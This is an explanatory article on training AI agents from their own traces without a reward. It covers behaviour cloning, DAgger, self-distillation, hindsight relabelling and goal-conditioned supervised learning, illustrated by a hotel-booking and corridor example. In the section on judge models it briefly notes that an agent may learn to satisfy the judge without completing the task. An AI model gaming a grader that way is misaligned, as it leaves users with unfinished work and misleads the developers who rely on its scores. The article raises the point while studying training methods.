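# Training AI agents on their own interaction traces without a reward signal

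## Agents, traces and training without a reward

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses an action. The environment may be a website, a program, a video game or the space around a robot arm. In most recent work, the agent is a large language model that can click, type and call other software. Each attempt at a task leaves a trace, which is a record of what the agent observed, what it did and what happened next. A working agent produces many traces, so developers would like to train on them. But the two standard ways of training an agent require either an expert who has already done the task well or a reward, which is a number that scores how each attempt turned out. Another family of methods turns the traces themselves into supervised training examples without using a reward. Research on these methods runs from experiments on small control tasks in 2019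 to language models that use websites and tools in 2025 and 2026.

### One agent and one form

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a hotel room for the third of April. The agent receives the instruction and the text of the hotel's booking page. It types a name into the first field, the browser returns the updated page, and the agent chooses its next action. It types 03/04 into the date field, picks the number of guests from a menu and presses the submit button. The site then shows a thank-you page. If the site reads dates month first, the agent has booked a room for the fourth of March, but the thank-you page doesn't show the mistake. This example builds on *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes how a form may appear to go through while the agent gets no indication of whether each piece of information was right.

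The *state* is whatever the agent can access at a given moment, here the contents of the page. The *policy* is the rule, here a neural network with adjustable parameters θ, that gives each possible action $a$ in state $s$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. A *trace* (also called a trajectory or rollout) is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one attempt, and its length in steps is the *horizon*, T. A *reward* is a number that measures how good an outcome was. It is *verifiable* when it comes from a reliable check, such as a test suite for a program.

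*Behaviour cloning* is supervised training of a policy to reproduce recorded actions, usually an expert's. Given N recorded pairs of a state $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the expert took there, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

A term is small when the policy gives the recorded action a high probability. It is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 for a probability of 0.1. For a language model, whose actions are pieces of text, training with this loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on an expert's traces. The loss contains no reward and does not take an action's consequences into account. The page that followed an action is used only as the next state in which to copy the expert.

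*Reinforcement learning* lets the policy act and then raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed. In the simplest version, each sampled action moves the parameters along $R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $R$ is the reward. Behaviour cloning uses the same gradient but gives every recorded action a weight of 1. The two methods therefore differ in the source of the actions and the weight on the gradient.

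### Why there is often no reward

A reward requires a way to check how the task ended. A computer can do this quickly for a maths problem with a known answer or a program with good tests. It can't do this for the booking form, because the hotel's software receives the contents of each field but has no record of what the guest wanted. Most websites and applications likewise do not indicate whether an agent succeeded, according to the conference summary of *Agent Learning via Early Experience*.

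Where a reward signal does exist, it may be hard to use. Tasks with many calls to outside tools often end in delayed or ambiguous outcomes, and a single score after forty steps gives little indication of which step was at fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also point out that most real-world environments for language agents lack reliable simulators, a standard way to reset, and platforms for evaluation at scale. Reinforcement learning usually needs many attempts at the same task, which is impractical when each attempt means making a booking with a real hotel.

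Developers can create a reward with a hand-written scoring function or a *judge model*, a language model asked whether a trace fulfils the instruction. A judge working from the booking trace sees the same thank-you page as the agent did, so it may well miss the wrong month too. The agent may also learn to satisfy the judge without completing the task. *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), which studies models that learn to write code from their own output, replaces the judge with a deterministic check that runs the program, partly on the grounds that such a check exposes no score to optimise. That works for programs, but it is hard to think of an equivalent check for the form.

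In their well-known paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for training agents on experience. They wrote that the supply of human data good enough to improve a strong agent is close to its limit, and that imitation alone probably cannot take AI beyond human ability in many important fields. They want agents to generate their own data by acting, because that data improves as the agent does. One of their examples is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system that started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs made by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

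They still want rewards, but *grounded* ones, which are quantities that the environment itself produces, such as exam results, heart rates, sales or error rates. A learned function would pick and combine these to suit the user's goal. They expect such signals to be plentiful once agents have rich connections to the world. This is only partly convincing for the hotel booking. The environment does produce a signal when the guest arrives on the third of April and there is no room, but it comes weeks late, reaches the front desk rather than the developer, and does not single out the date field. AlphaProof had a checker for every proof, whereas an agent that fills in forms has plenty of experience and very little grading, so the developer has to get supervision out of the traces in some other way.

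### Copying an expert, and how errors compound

Most developers of language agents have so far fallen back on behaviour cloning. Its best-known weakness is that the expert's traces contain only the states that the expert reached. For example, if the cloned policy types a date in a format the site rejects, the page shows an error message that appears in no expert trace. The policy wasn't trained on such a page, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and may lead to a page even less like those in the traces.

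Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action, averaged over the states that the expert visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of the learned policy and $J(\pi^*)$ that of the expert, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

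The bound grows with the square of the number of steps, T, because the agent has T chances to slip, each with a probability of about ε, and one slip can at worst spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. With ε at 1%, the bound allows 1 extra lost step on a ten-step form, 25 on a fifty-step task and 100 on a hundred-step task, where it no longer guarantees anything. If each slip spoiled only its own step, the fifty-step task would lose half a step on average. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points out that the bound is tight, meaning that on some problems the loss does grow with the square of T. This is the worst case, and on many tasks the loss is smaller.

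The same paper introduced DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which addresses the mismatch between the expert's states and the learner's. Training begins with ordinary cloning. The cloned policy then acts, and its own mistakes affect which states it reaches. The expert labels each state the policy visited with the action the expert would have taken there. The developer adds these pairs to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. On the booking form, the agent would trigger the red error message itself, and a person who would never have triggered it would record how to recover correctly.

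DAgger guarantees an extra cost of at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where ε measures how well the best single policy could match the expert on the states that the learners visited, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows linearly with the horizon T. When recovery is impossible, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of the horizon. For example, u stays small when the mistake is a wrong date that the agent can still edit, but not when it is a payment that has already left the account.

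Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained no examples of recovery. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training, each with one lap of about a thousand data points. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle, since no training example began from that position. The policies trained with DAgger also got stuck there in the early rounds, but they then received the expert's labels for that position and learned to get out.

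Later theory, from 2024, suggests that the horizon penalty is less general than this. Suppose the developer trains with the logarithmic loss given above and uses a single network for every step, and this network can represent the expert. The loss adds up over a whole trace, so a low value limits the chance that the policy departs from the expert *anywhere* along the trace. With n traces from an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, that chance shrinks roughly as $\log|\Pi| / n$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, regardless of the horizon. A departure then lowers the total reward by at most R, the range of the total reward for the task. If the task gives one point at the end for a correct booking, R is 1 and the penalty for length disappears. If every step can earn a point, R equals T and the penalty is linear, which researchers had previously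 thought they could get only with an expert available to query during training.

This does not contradict the older bound, which holds for any given ε. The newer analysis shows that ε can fall faster with more data than the older reasoning assumed. How much this helps depends on n. If a developer has a few hundred demonstrations and the websites keep changing, the policy may still encounter unfamiliar pages all the time, and DAgger's labels remain useful for those pages. Collecting the labels takes a lot of work, since a person has to inspect the agent's states in every round. The expert also still provides all the information about what to do, and the agent's own traces only determine which states the expert has to label.

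### Copying oneself

A small calculation shows why training an agent to clone its own actions does not change the agent on average, although it would be much easier than collecting actions from an expert.

At the date field, let action A be typing the day first and action B typing the month first. The policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3, and B happens to be correct. A single adjustable number z, the *logit* for A, sets these probabilities through $\pi(A) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so that raising z favours A. The derivative of $\log \pi(A)$ with respect to z is 1 − 0.7 = +0.3, and the derivative of $\log \pi(B)$ is −0.7. These are the pushes that z receives when training copies A or copies B. The agent produces A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and so the expected update is

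$$0.7 \times 0.3 \; - \; 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.$$

The frequent small updates from the common action and the infrequent large updates from the rare action cancel on average, whatever the action probabilities. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) prove for language models, in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, that the average of $\nabla \log \pi$ under the policy's own probabilities equals the gradient of the sum of those probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

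With a reward of 1 for B and 0 for A, A's term drops out and the expected update becomes 0.3 × (−0.7) = −0.21. One step of size 1 therefore lowers the logit and raises B's probability from 0.30 to about 0.35. The agent tried the same actions as before, so the difference comes only from the added information that B was right.

Discarding every attempt that contains A and training on the rest has the same effect, because each kept attempt counts as 1 and each discarded one as 0. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes supervised fine-tuning as reward-weighted training in which every retained trace has a reward of 1. Filtering for success therefore amounts to using a reward, and it requires a way to recognise success.

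The policy can still change in practice when the average update is zero. If a batch of ten attempts happens to contain eight A's, the average update for that batch is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = +0.10, toward A. If training fits the batch exactly, the policy then chooses A 80% of the time. It draws its next ten attempts at that rate, and nothing pulls it back to 70%. Over enough rounds, one of the two actions disappears. Starting from 70%, the probability that only A, the wrong action, remains is 0.7.

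Sampling can also push the updates in a fixed direction. Developers often sample text from a language model at a *temperature* below 1, which makes likely choices more likely by raising each probability to the power 1/temperature and rescaling. At a temperature of 0.8, A comes up about 74% of the time, and the expected update rises from zero to about +0.04. Ten rounds of exact fitting at that setting would take A above 99.9%, whether or not A is correct.

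In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) sampled at this temperature to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on its own solutions to coding problems. Training without a correctness filter lowered the model's scores on both held-out coding tests. When the model first checked its solutions in several stages and kept only those that passed every check, training on them raised the two scores by up to 4.2 and 6.7 points. Sharpening is probably only part of the reason for the drop, since the unfiltered data also contained many wrong solutions.

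Sampling settings can also push a model in a useful direction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues changed the temperature, cut off the least likely words and trained models on their own raw output without checking it for correctness. One Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters went from 42.4% to 55.3% on a coding benchmark. In a stress test at a temperature of 2 with no cut-off, about 62% of the samples contained no extractable code, yet the model still rose to 48.1%, so copying good programs can hardly be the main explanation. The researchers suggest that training on the altered samples reshapes the model's probabilities. With the cut-off, they argue, training removes stray alternatives where the code allows only one continuation and keeps several options open where more than one would work.

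So a model can gain something from its own unchecked output if the sampling rule changes the target. For an agent, this is a narrow exception. The cut-off rule relies on improbable words being mostly mistakes, which is usually true in the middle of a line of code but not at the date field, where the correct action is an improbable one.

### Where new information can enter

To correct the date, and not merely become surer of its habits, the policy needs training data with some information that its own choices do not already contain. It can come from several places, and most of them require no score:

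- **A changed goal.** The developer replaces the instruction with one that the attempt did fulfil, which researchers call hindsight relabelling. The failed booking is a perfectly good example of how to book a room for the fourth of March.
- **A selection of attempts.** The developer copies some traces and drops others; copying only the successes is called success conditioning. The information sits in the filter, which, as *The Verifier is the Curriculum* observes, defines what the model learns next.
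- **The observed consequence.** The model learns to predict what the environment shows after an action, for instance the error message that follows an impossible date.
- **A comparison with an expert.** The agent's action and its result stand beside the expert's choice in the same state, and the model trains on an explanation of why the expert's choice was better.
- **A corrected action.** Someone or something replaces the recorded action with a better one before the policy copies it, as the expert does in DAgger.

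## Goal-conditioned supervised learning: copying an attempt under the goal it reached

Changing the goal after an attempt is an old idea. *Learning to Achieve Goals* (Kaelbling, 1993) studied agents whose goal keeps changing, such as a delivery robot that gets a new destination whenever it arrives somewhere. For every combination of state, first action and goal, Kaelbling's algorithm stores the expected number of steps to the goal. Suppose the robot moves one square east on its way to the kitchen. The move would have had the same result if the robot had been heading for the office, so the algorithm can use it to update the estimated distances to the kitchen, the office and every other square. A companion paper, *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, called this all-goals updating. With changing goals, it needed about a tenth as much data as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning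 method. The algorithm uses no reward, but it picks the action with the shortest estimated distance to the goal rather than copying past actions.

### Hindsight Experience Replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) applied the idea to neural networks. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot passes to the right of the net. An ordinary learning algorithm learns almost nothing from the miss, although the shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) therefore stores each step of an attempt several times, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and again with goals it reached in the same attempt.

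For every extra copy, the algorithm computes the reward again under the new goal. It then trains a value function $Q(s,a,g)$, a network that estimates the total future reward after action a in state s when the goal is g. In one version, the training target for this network is

$$y = r(s,a,g') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',g'),$$

where g′ is the new goal, s′ is the next state and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. HER is therefore still reinforcement learning. It needs a reward function that it can evaluate for any goal, and the agent chooses actions by their estimated value instead of copying recorded ones.

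*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) states that HER assumes a yes-or-no reward for every goal and a known function that maps any state to the goal it fulfils. For a box on a table, the function just returns the box's position. The function is much less obvious for a website, where a language model has to write the new goal in words.

The gains from relabelling were large. In one test, the agent had to turn a random string of n bits into a target string by flipping one bit at a time, with a reward of −1 at every step until it succeeded. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that starts by acting at random practically never sees the target. The learning algorithm solved the task for up to 13 bits without HER and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck, and pick up a box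 and hold it at a target. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with HER and none without it. However, half of the pick-and-place attempts started with the box already in the arm's grip. On a physical robot, the pick-and-place policy succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noisy observations.

Developers still combine relabelling with reinforcement learning. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this combination to robots that take instructions in words. When the robot fails at a task, the method relabels the attempt with a task it did accomplish and trains on the relabelled attempt.

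### Cloning the relabelled attempts

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped both the computed reward and the value function. Whatever state an attempt ends in, its actions demonstrate one way of getting there, so a developer can clone them as if they came from an expert. Their method, *goal-conditioned supervised learning* (GCSL), trains a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, g, h)$, which takes as inputs the state s, a goal g and the number of steps h that remain. A goal here is simply a state that the agent should end up in. Training repeats five steps:

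1. Draw a goal from the range of goals that the agent should master, and give it to the current policy.
2. Let the policy act for T steps and record the trace, whether or not it reaches the goal.
3. Pair every state in the trace, and the action that followed, with each later state as the goal and the number of steps in between as h.
4. Add these tuples to the ones from all earlier attempts.
5. Train the policy on the whole dataset by behaviour cloning, which raises $\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, g = s_{t+h}, h)$.

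Take a corridor with numbered cells, in which the agent moves one cell left or right at each step. It starts in cell 0 with the instruction to reach cell 5, and it visits cells 0, 1, 2 and 1. The attempt has failed, but its three actions (right, right, left) yield six training tuples:

| State | Action | New goal | Steps left | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | right | 1 | 1 | the direct move |
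| 1 | right | 2 | 1 | the direct move |
| 2 | left | 1 | 1 | the direct move |
| 0 | right | 2 | 2 | the first move of the shortest route |
| 1 | right | 1 | 2 | a detour: leave the goal and come back |
| 0 | right | 1 | 3 | a useful first move, though the agent later overshot |

Five of the six tuples teach a useful action. In the last row, the agent took three steps to make a one-step trip, but the tuple copies only the first step, which was correct. The detour comes from the attempt's second step, when the agent left cell 1, and it then returned. Leaving was pointless if the agent could have stood still, but unavoidable if it had to move at every step.

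Cell 5, the agent's original goal, appears in none of the tuples, and it will enter the data only if a later attempt happens to reach it. A network might still learn the general rule of moving right whenever the goal has a higher number than the current cell, but six tuples can't guarantee that. Longer traces yield many more tuples, because the number of pairs of states grows roughly with the square of the trace's length. A trace with 50 states gives 1,225 tuples.

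The trace also contains no example of stopping. *Learning Distance-Conditioned Object Transport for Humanoid Loco-Manipulation from a Single Motion Clip* (2026) describes this problem for a humanoid robot that learns to move an object from one recorded motion. Relabelling can turn each intermediate position of the object into a goal, but in the recording the object always moves on. The paper proposes constructing extra demonstrations that end at these positions.

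As the calculation for the date field showed, a policy that clones its own actions doesn't change on average. Relabelling gets around this because the policy copies an action under a different goal from the one it was pursuing. Suppose an untrained policy in cell 1 has one step left and goes left or right with equal probability, whatever the goal. Every attempt that goes right ends in cell 2 and enters the dataset under goal 2, and every attempt that goes left enters it under goal 0. Under goal 2, then, the data contain only the action "right". Each copy at first pushes the logit for "right" up by 0.5, and no opposite update cancels it. In general, cloning moves the policy toward

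$$\tilde{\pi}(a \mid s, g, h) = P_{\text{old}}(a_t = a \mid s_t = s,\; s_{t+h} = g).$$

This is the fraction of recorded visits to state s in which the agent took action a, counting only the visits where the agent was in g exactly h steps later. The new information is where each action led, which the trace already contains.

### What the theorems guarantee

The objective of GCSL is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the attempt ends, averaged over the goals it may receive:

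$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\left[P_{\pi}(s_T = g)\right].$$

Speed doesn't count by this measure. Even the detour in the corridor is faultless, because the agent gets back to cell 1 in time. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the choice of measure matters, because a relabelled trace is a perfect example of how to be at its goal at the end, but usually not of how to get there as fast as possible.

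What training maximises is the log-probability of the recorded actions. If the developer relabels each trace only with its final state, this is

$$J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_{t} \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, g = s_T,\, h = T-t)\right],$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced the traces τ. Their first theorem (3.1) connects the two quantities:

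$$J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C.$$

Here α measures how much the new and old policies' action probabilities differ in the situation where they differ most, and C doesn't depend on the new policy. Better cloning raises a lower bound on the success rate, as long as the new policy stays close to the old one.

The proof starts with the attempts that reached their intended goal, where cloning makes sense, and then adds the relabelled misses. A log-probability is never above zero, so adding these terms cannot raise the total, which remains a valid lower bound. The gap introduced by relabelling closes as the policy stops missing, or as the missed attempts come to resemble the successful ones.

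The theorem's lower bound is weak in practice. Ghosh and colleagues used tasks of fifty steps, for which the factor 4T(T−1) is 9,800. The penalty therefore exceeds 1, the highest possible success rate, once α passes about 0.01. The theorem gives a reason to expect small updates to help, but it doesn't predict how well a trained agent will do.

Their second theorem (3.2) applies to deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also requires that the old policy gives every action some probability in every situation. Suppose the trained policy's action probabilities differ by at most ε from those of the policy that maximises the GCSL objective, for every state, goal and number of remaining steps. Then

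$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) < \varepsilon T,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. The corridor shows why. If some trace went from cell 1 to goal g in h steps and began with "right", then "right" leads to a cell from which the agent can still reach g in h − 1 steps. A policy that only copies such actions never puts the goal out of reach, and the trained policy departs from it with a probability of at most ε at each of T steps. With ε at 1%, a fifty-step task loses at most 50 percentage points of success. The loss grows with T, and not with its square as in Ross and Bagnell's bound for cloning an expert, because a whole attempt is worth only one point. However, ε has to hold even in situations that the agent has hardly ever visited, and no finite set of traces can ensure that.

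The theorem requires a deterministic environment because otherwise a copied action may have reached its goal by luck, and imitating relabelled traces can then make a policy worse. But a little randomness need not do much harm. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, for GCSL and related methods, the success rate varies continuously near deterministic environments.

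Ghosh and colleagues call GCSL a reinforcement learning algorithm, not imitation learning. The agent starts from scratch, has no expert and improves by acting. The objective J is also the expected reward of an agent that gets 1 if it ends at the goal and 0 otherwise. The choice of label is partly a matter of definition, because the reward appears in the objective and the proofs but training never computes it. If it did, every relabelled tuple would get a reward of 1, since its new goal is a state the agent reached, and the update would be the same as cloning.

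### Tests on five control tasks

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving a point through four connected rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a rocket in the game Lunar Lander, opening a cabinet door to a given angle, and turning a valve with a nine-jointed claw. They measured the agent's distance from the goal at the end of each attempt.

"Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning" compared GCSL with two reinforcement learning methods, TD3-HER and PPO. TD3-HER combines HER with a newer value-based algorithm than the ones used with HER in 2017. PPO, a widely used method that doesn't relabel, received a reward whenever the agent was close enough to the goal. GCSL did much better than both on block pushing and the claw, and slightly better on Lunar Lander. It roughly matched or beat the better of the two on navigation, while PPO was slightly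 better than GCSL at opening the door. GCSL's results also varied less than TD3-HER's across nine combinations of network size and update frequency.

The agent learned much more slowly when a random policy collected all the traces, so it matters that the agent keeps collecting traces with its improved policy. Restricting the new goals to states at most three steps ahead also hurt performance. The theory assumes that the network receives the number of remaining steps, but in the main tests it didn't. Supplying this number sped up learning on Lunar Lander but made block pushing worse, because the agent explored less effectively.

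The agent's paths were fairly direct, though not always the shortest. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that sharing one network across all time horizons keeps the agent's behaviour consistent, and so discourages detours.

Exploration is a more serious limitation, because nothing in the method makes the agent look for new states. The agent acted at random for its first 10,000 steps and then took the policy's most probable action. In the corridor, an agent that keeps turning back at cell 2 would become very good at reaching cells 0, 1 and 2 but would get no examples of reaching the cells beyond them. The tasks were also small. At most about a dozen numbers describe a state, and a developer can specify a goal as coordinates.

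### The same procedure on human play

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) cloned relabelled data before GCSL did. It used recordings of people steering a simulated robot arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding door, a block and three buttons. They had no assigned task and did whatever they were curious about. The simpler of the paper's two training methods cuts a random window from the recording, treats the window's last observation as the goal and clones the actions that led there. GCSL differs only in where its data comes from.

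In play data especially, the same start and goal can go with quite different actions, since a person can place a ball in a cup, toss it in or bounce it in. A policy trained to fit all of them at once may do none of them properly. Lynch and colleagues' second method learns a compact code for each way of reaching a goal, and the policy follows one sampled code at a time. This improved success rates on some tasks by up to 50 percentage points. *DreamFormer* (2026), a paper on a robot system, still lists the problem as a challenge for learning from play.

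With the codes, a single policy trained on about seven hours of play succeeded in 85.5% of attempts on 18 tasks. Eighteen separate policies, each cloned from 100 expert demonstrations of its own task, averaged 70.3%. The expert data totaled about ninety minutes, while a policy trained on thirty minutes of play reached 71.8%. These models received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images.

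The result shows that relabelled cloning doesn't need task labels. It is weaker evidence that agents can learn from their own failures, because the person at the controls already knows that drawers open and buttons can be pressed. In the same amount of time, human play covered about 14 times as much of the environment as random exploration. In *Learning to Play by Imitating Humans* (2020), a robot first clones human play, then plays by itself. Goal-conditioned training on both kinds of play works substantially better than training on human play alone.

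Relabelling expert demonstrations is safer still. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (Ding, Phielipp and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an expert takes roughly the shortest route to the goal, so the expert also reaches each state along the way by roughly the shortest route. An agent's own wandering, such as the walk from cell 1 to cell 2 and back, breaks this assumption, so GCSL can only be trained to reach the goal by the end of the attempt.

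### Learning from the goal that the agent missed

GCSL doesn't use the fact that the agent in the corridor failed to reach cell 5, its intended goal. *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger et al., 2025) introduces GCSL with negative feedback (GCSL-NF), which does. For each action, a network estimates the probability $p_\theta$ that taking it in state $s$ will bring the agent close to goal $g$, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

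Each trace trains this network twice. Under the relabelled goals, the estimate for the recorded action moves toward 1, while a weaker term pushes the estimates for all actions toward 0. Under the original goal, the target is $p_\varphi(s_T, g)$, the output of a second network that estimates how similar the final state is to the goal. The loss for the original goal is

$$L_o = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T-t}\, H\big(p_\theta(s_t, a_t, g),\; p_\varphi(s_T, g)\big)\right],$$

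where H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the estimate equals the target, and the factor $\gamma^{T-t}$ gives later actions more weight.

The similarity network also learns from traces alone. Two states count as close if they are within a few steps (five in the main tests) of each other in the same trace, and as distant if they are further apart or come from different traces. Two points on opposite sides of a wall can therefore count as distant even if the straight line between them is short.

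If the similarity between cells 1 and 5 is 0.1, all three actions in the corridor attempt get a target of 0.1 under goal 5. That is appropriate for the step left from cell 2, but too low for the two steps right, which were correct. The weighting reduces this problem only slightly, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the signal doesn't identify what caused a failure. The similarity works much like a reward, except that nobody has to write a scoring function or label an attempt.

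They compared the method with plain GCSL, HER and other baselines on simulated tasks. The table gives the average final distance from the goal, where lower is better, for GCSL, GCSL-NF and a version of HER:

| Task | GCSL | HER | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation in an open area | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.085 |
| Navigation around an obstacle | 0.341 | 0.299 | 0.152 |
| Navigation through four rooms | 0.781 | 0.658 | 0.495 |
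| Navigation by laser range readings | 0.435 | 0.734 | 0.344 |
| Pushing a puck (distance of the puck) | 0.306 | 0.463 | 0.078 |

GCSL missed by more than the width of the puck (0.2), and GCSL-NF by less than half that width. Plain GCSL also did worse than HER on three of the five tasks, which makes the good results from 2019 less impressive. But the comparison may understate HER's performance, because Zhang and colleagues gave it a reward based on straight-line distance. Andrychowicz and colleagues had found that HER failed on all three of their robot-arm tasks with distance-based rewards but worked with yes-or-no ones. The comparison between GCSL-NF and GCSL is cleaner. Negative feedback helped on every task in the table, but not on a separate, simple reaching task with a robot arm, where GCSL ended 0.013 from the goal and GCSL-NF 0.036.

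In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues biased each policy toward always moving right before training, to test whether the agent could recover. GCSL never did, because it relabeled every walk to the right as a successful example of reaching a goal on the right, and copying these examples strengthened the bias. With negative feedback, the agent also received low targets whenever it walked right and the commanded goal lay elsewhere. It began to try other actions and ended up almost as good as an agent without the initial bias.

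## What copied attempts optimise, and where reinforcement learning differs

GCSL strengthened the agent's rightward bias because relabelled cloning starts from whatever the agent already does. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) used Bayes' rule to make this precise. They worked out which policy this training produces with unlimited data, and whether that policy is better than the one that collected the traces. They call these methods *outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning*, because the new label can be any outcome of an attempt, such as a final state, a total score or a description in words.

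### Averaging and reweighting

Let $\beta(a \mid s, g)$ be the probability that the old policy takes action a in state s while pursuing goal g. Relabelling ignores the original goals, so it pools everything the agent did in s. The result is the average policy

$$\bar\beta(a \mid s) = \sum_{g} p(g \mid s)\,\beta(a \mid s, g),$$

where $p(g \mid s)$ is the share of visits to s on which the agent was pursuing g. Cloning then fits how often each action came before a given outcome g′. By Bayes' rule, this is

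$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g') = \bar\beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g' \mid s, a)}{P(g' \mid s)}.$$

Here $P(g' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching g′ after taking action a in state s, and $P(g' \mid s)$ is the same probability averaged over the pooled actions. One round of training therefore averages the agent's behaviour across all goals and reweights it to favour actions that tend to lead to g′.

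The reweighting step is sound. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that $P(g' \mid s, a)$ equals the value function Q for a reward that the agent would receive on reaching g′. The cloned policy therefore behaves as if it used a value function, although none is trained. They also prove that reweighting never makes the average policy worse at any goal. However, the agent was using a policy that took its goal into account, and averaging can lose some of that knowledge.

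### Copying one's own accidents

Suppose an agent has a single choice to make. Action 1 reaches goal A with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends at goal B, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent already takes the right action every time, so it succeeds in 90% of its attempts. In 100 attempts, half of them for each goal, the typical counts are:

| Commanded goal | Action taken | Ended at A | Ended at B |
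|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 45 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 45 |

Relabelling files 50 attempts under goal A. In 45 of them the agent took action 1, and in the other 5 it was trying to reach B and ended up at A by accident. The cloned policy therefore takes the right action only 90% of the time, and its success rate is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

Another round doesn't recover the lost performance, because across both goals the agent still takes each action half of the time. The formula gives 0.9 again, and success stays at 82%. An untrained agent that picks at random would also reach 82% after one round and then stop improving, so the same procedure greatly improves an untrained agent but makes an expert agent worse.

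The loss disappears if outcomes are deterministic, because every attempt that ends at A then contains action 1 and the cloned policy always takes it. This fits Ghosh and colleagues' second theorem, which holds only for deterministic environments. The loss also disappears if the developer copies only the attempts that reached the goal the agent was given. That leaves 45 attempts under A, all with action 1, and the success rate stays at 90%. But a weak agent rarely reaches the goal it was given, and relabelling was meant to make use of the attempts that miss it.

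The problem gets worse when one goal is attempted more often than the other. If 90 of the 100 attempts are for goal A, action 1 ends at B by accident in 9 of them. Of the 10 attempts for goal B, 9 end there with action 2. The traces labelled with goal B are then split evenly between the two actions, and success at that goal falls from 90% to 50%. If the developer trains each new round only on traces from the latest policy, success at goal B falls to about 40%, then 33%, and continues towards 10%.

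Eysenbach and colleagues use a similar one-step problem with two equally likely tasks, where relabelled cloning lowers the agent's reward by about 13%. This counterexample proves that the cloned policy can fall short of the best one, can be worse than the policy that collected the data, and can get worse with each repeated round. A larger network or more data wouldn't help, because the fault is in the training objective.

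Averaging across goals helps when they all call for similar actions, because it pools useful data and gives better estimates. It has no effect if the agent passes through different states for different goals. It does harm when goals share states but need different actions, as is probably the case on a website's home page, where nearly every task starts. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this harm more often when goals and starting points vary widely and when outcomes are random.

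Their correction, *normalised* outcome-conditioned cloning, divides the average back out. The developer trains a second network to clone the same traces without any goal as input, so that it learns $\bar\beta$. The new policy is then

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s, g) \propto \beta(a \mid s, g)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s, g)}{\bar\beta(a \mid s)}.$$

In the example with equally common goals, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 for the right action and 0.1/0.5 for the wrong one, so each round multiplies the odds of the right action by nine. An agent that starts at random takes the right action 90% of the time after one round, 98.8% after two and 99.9% after three. An agent that already takes the right action every time continues to do so.

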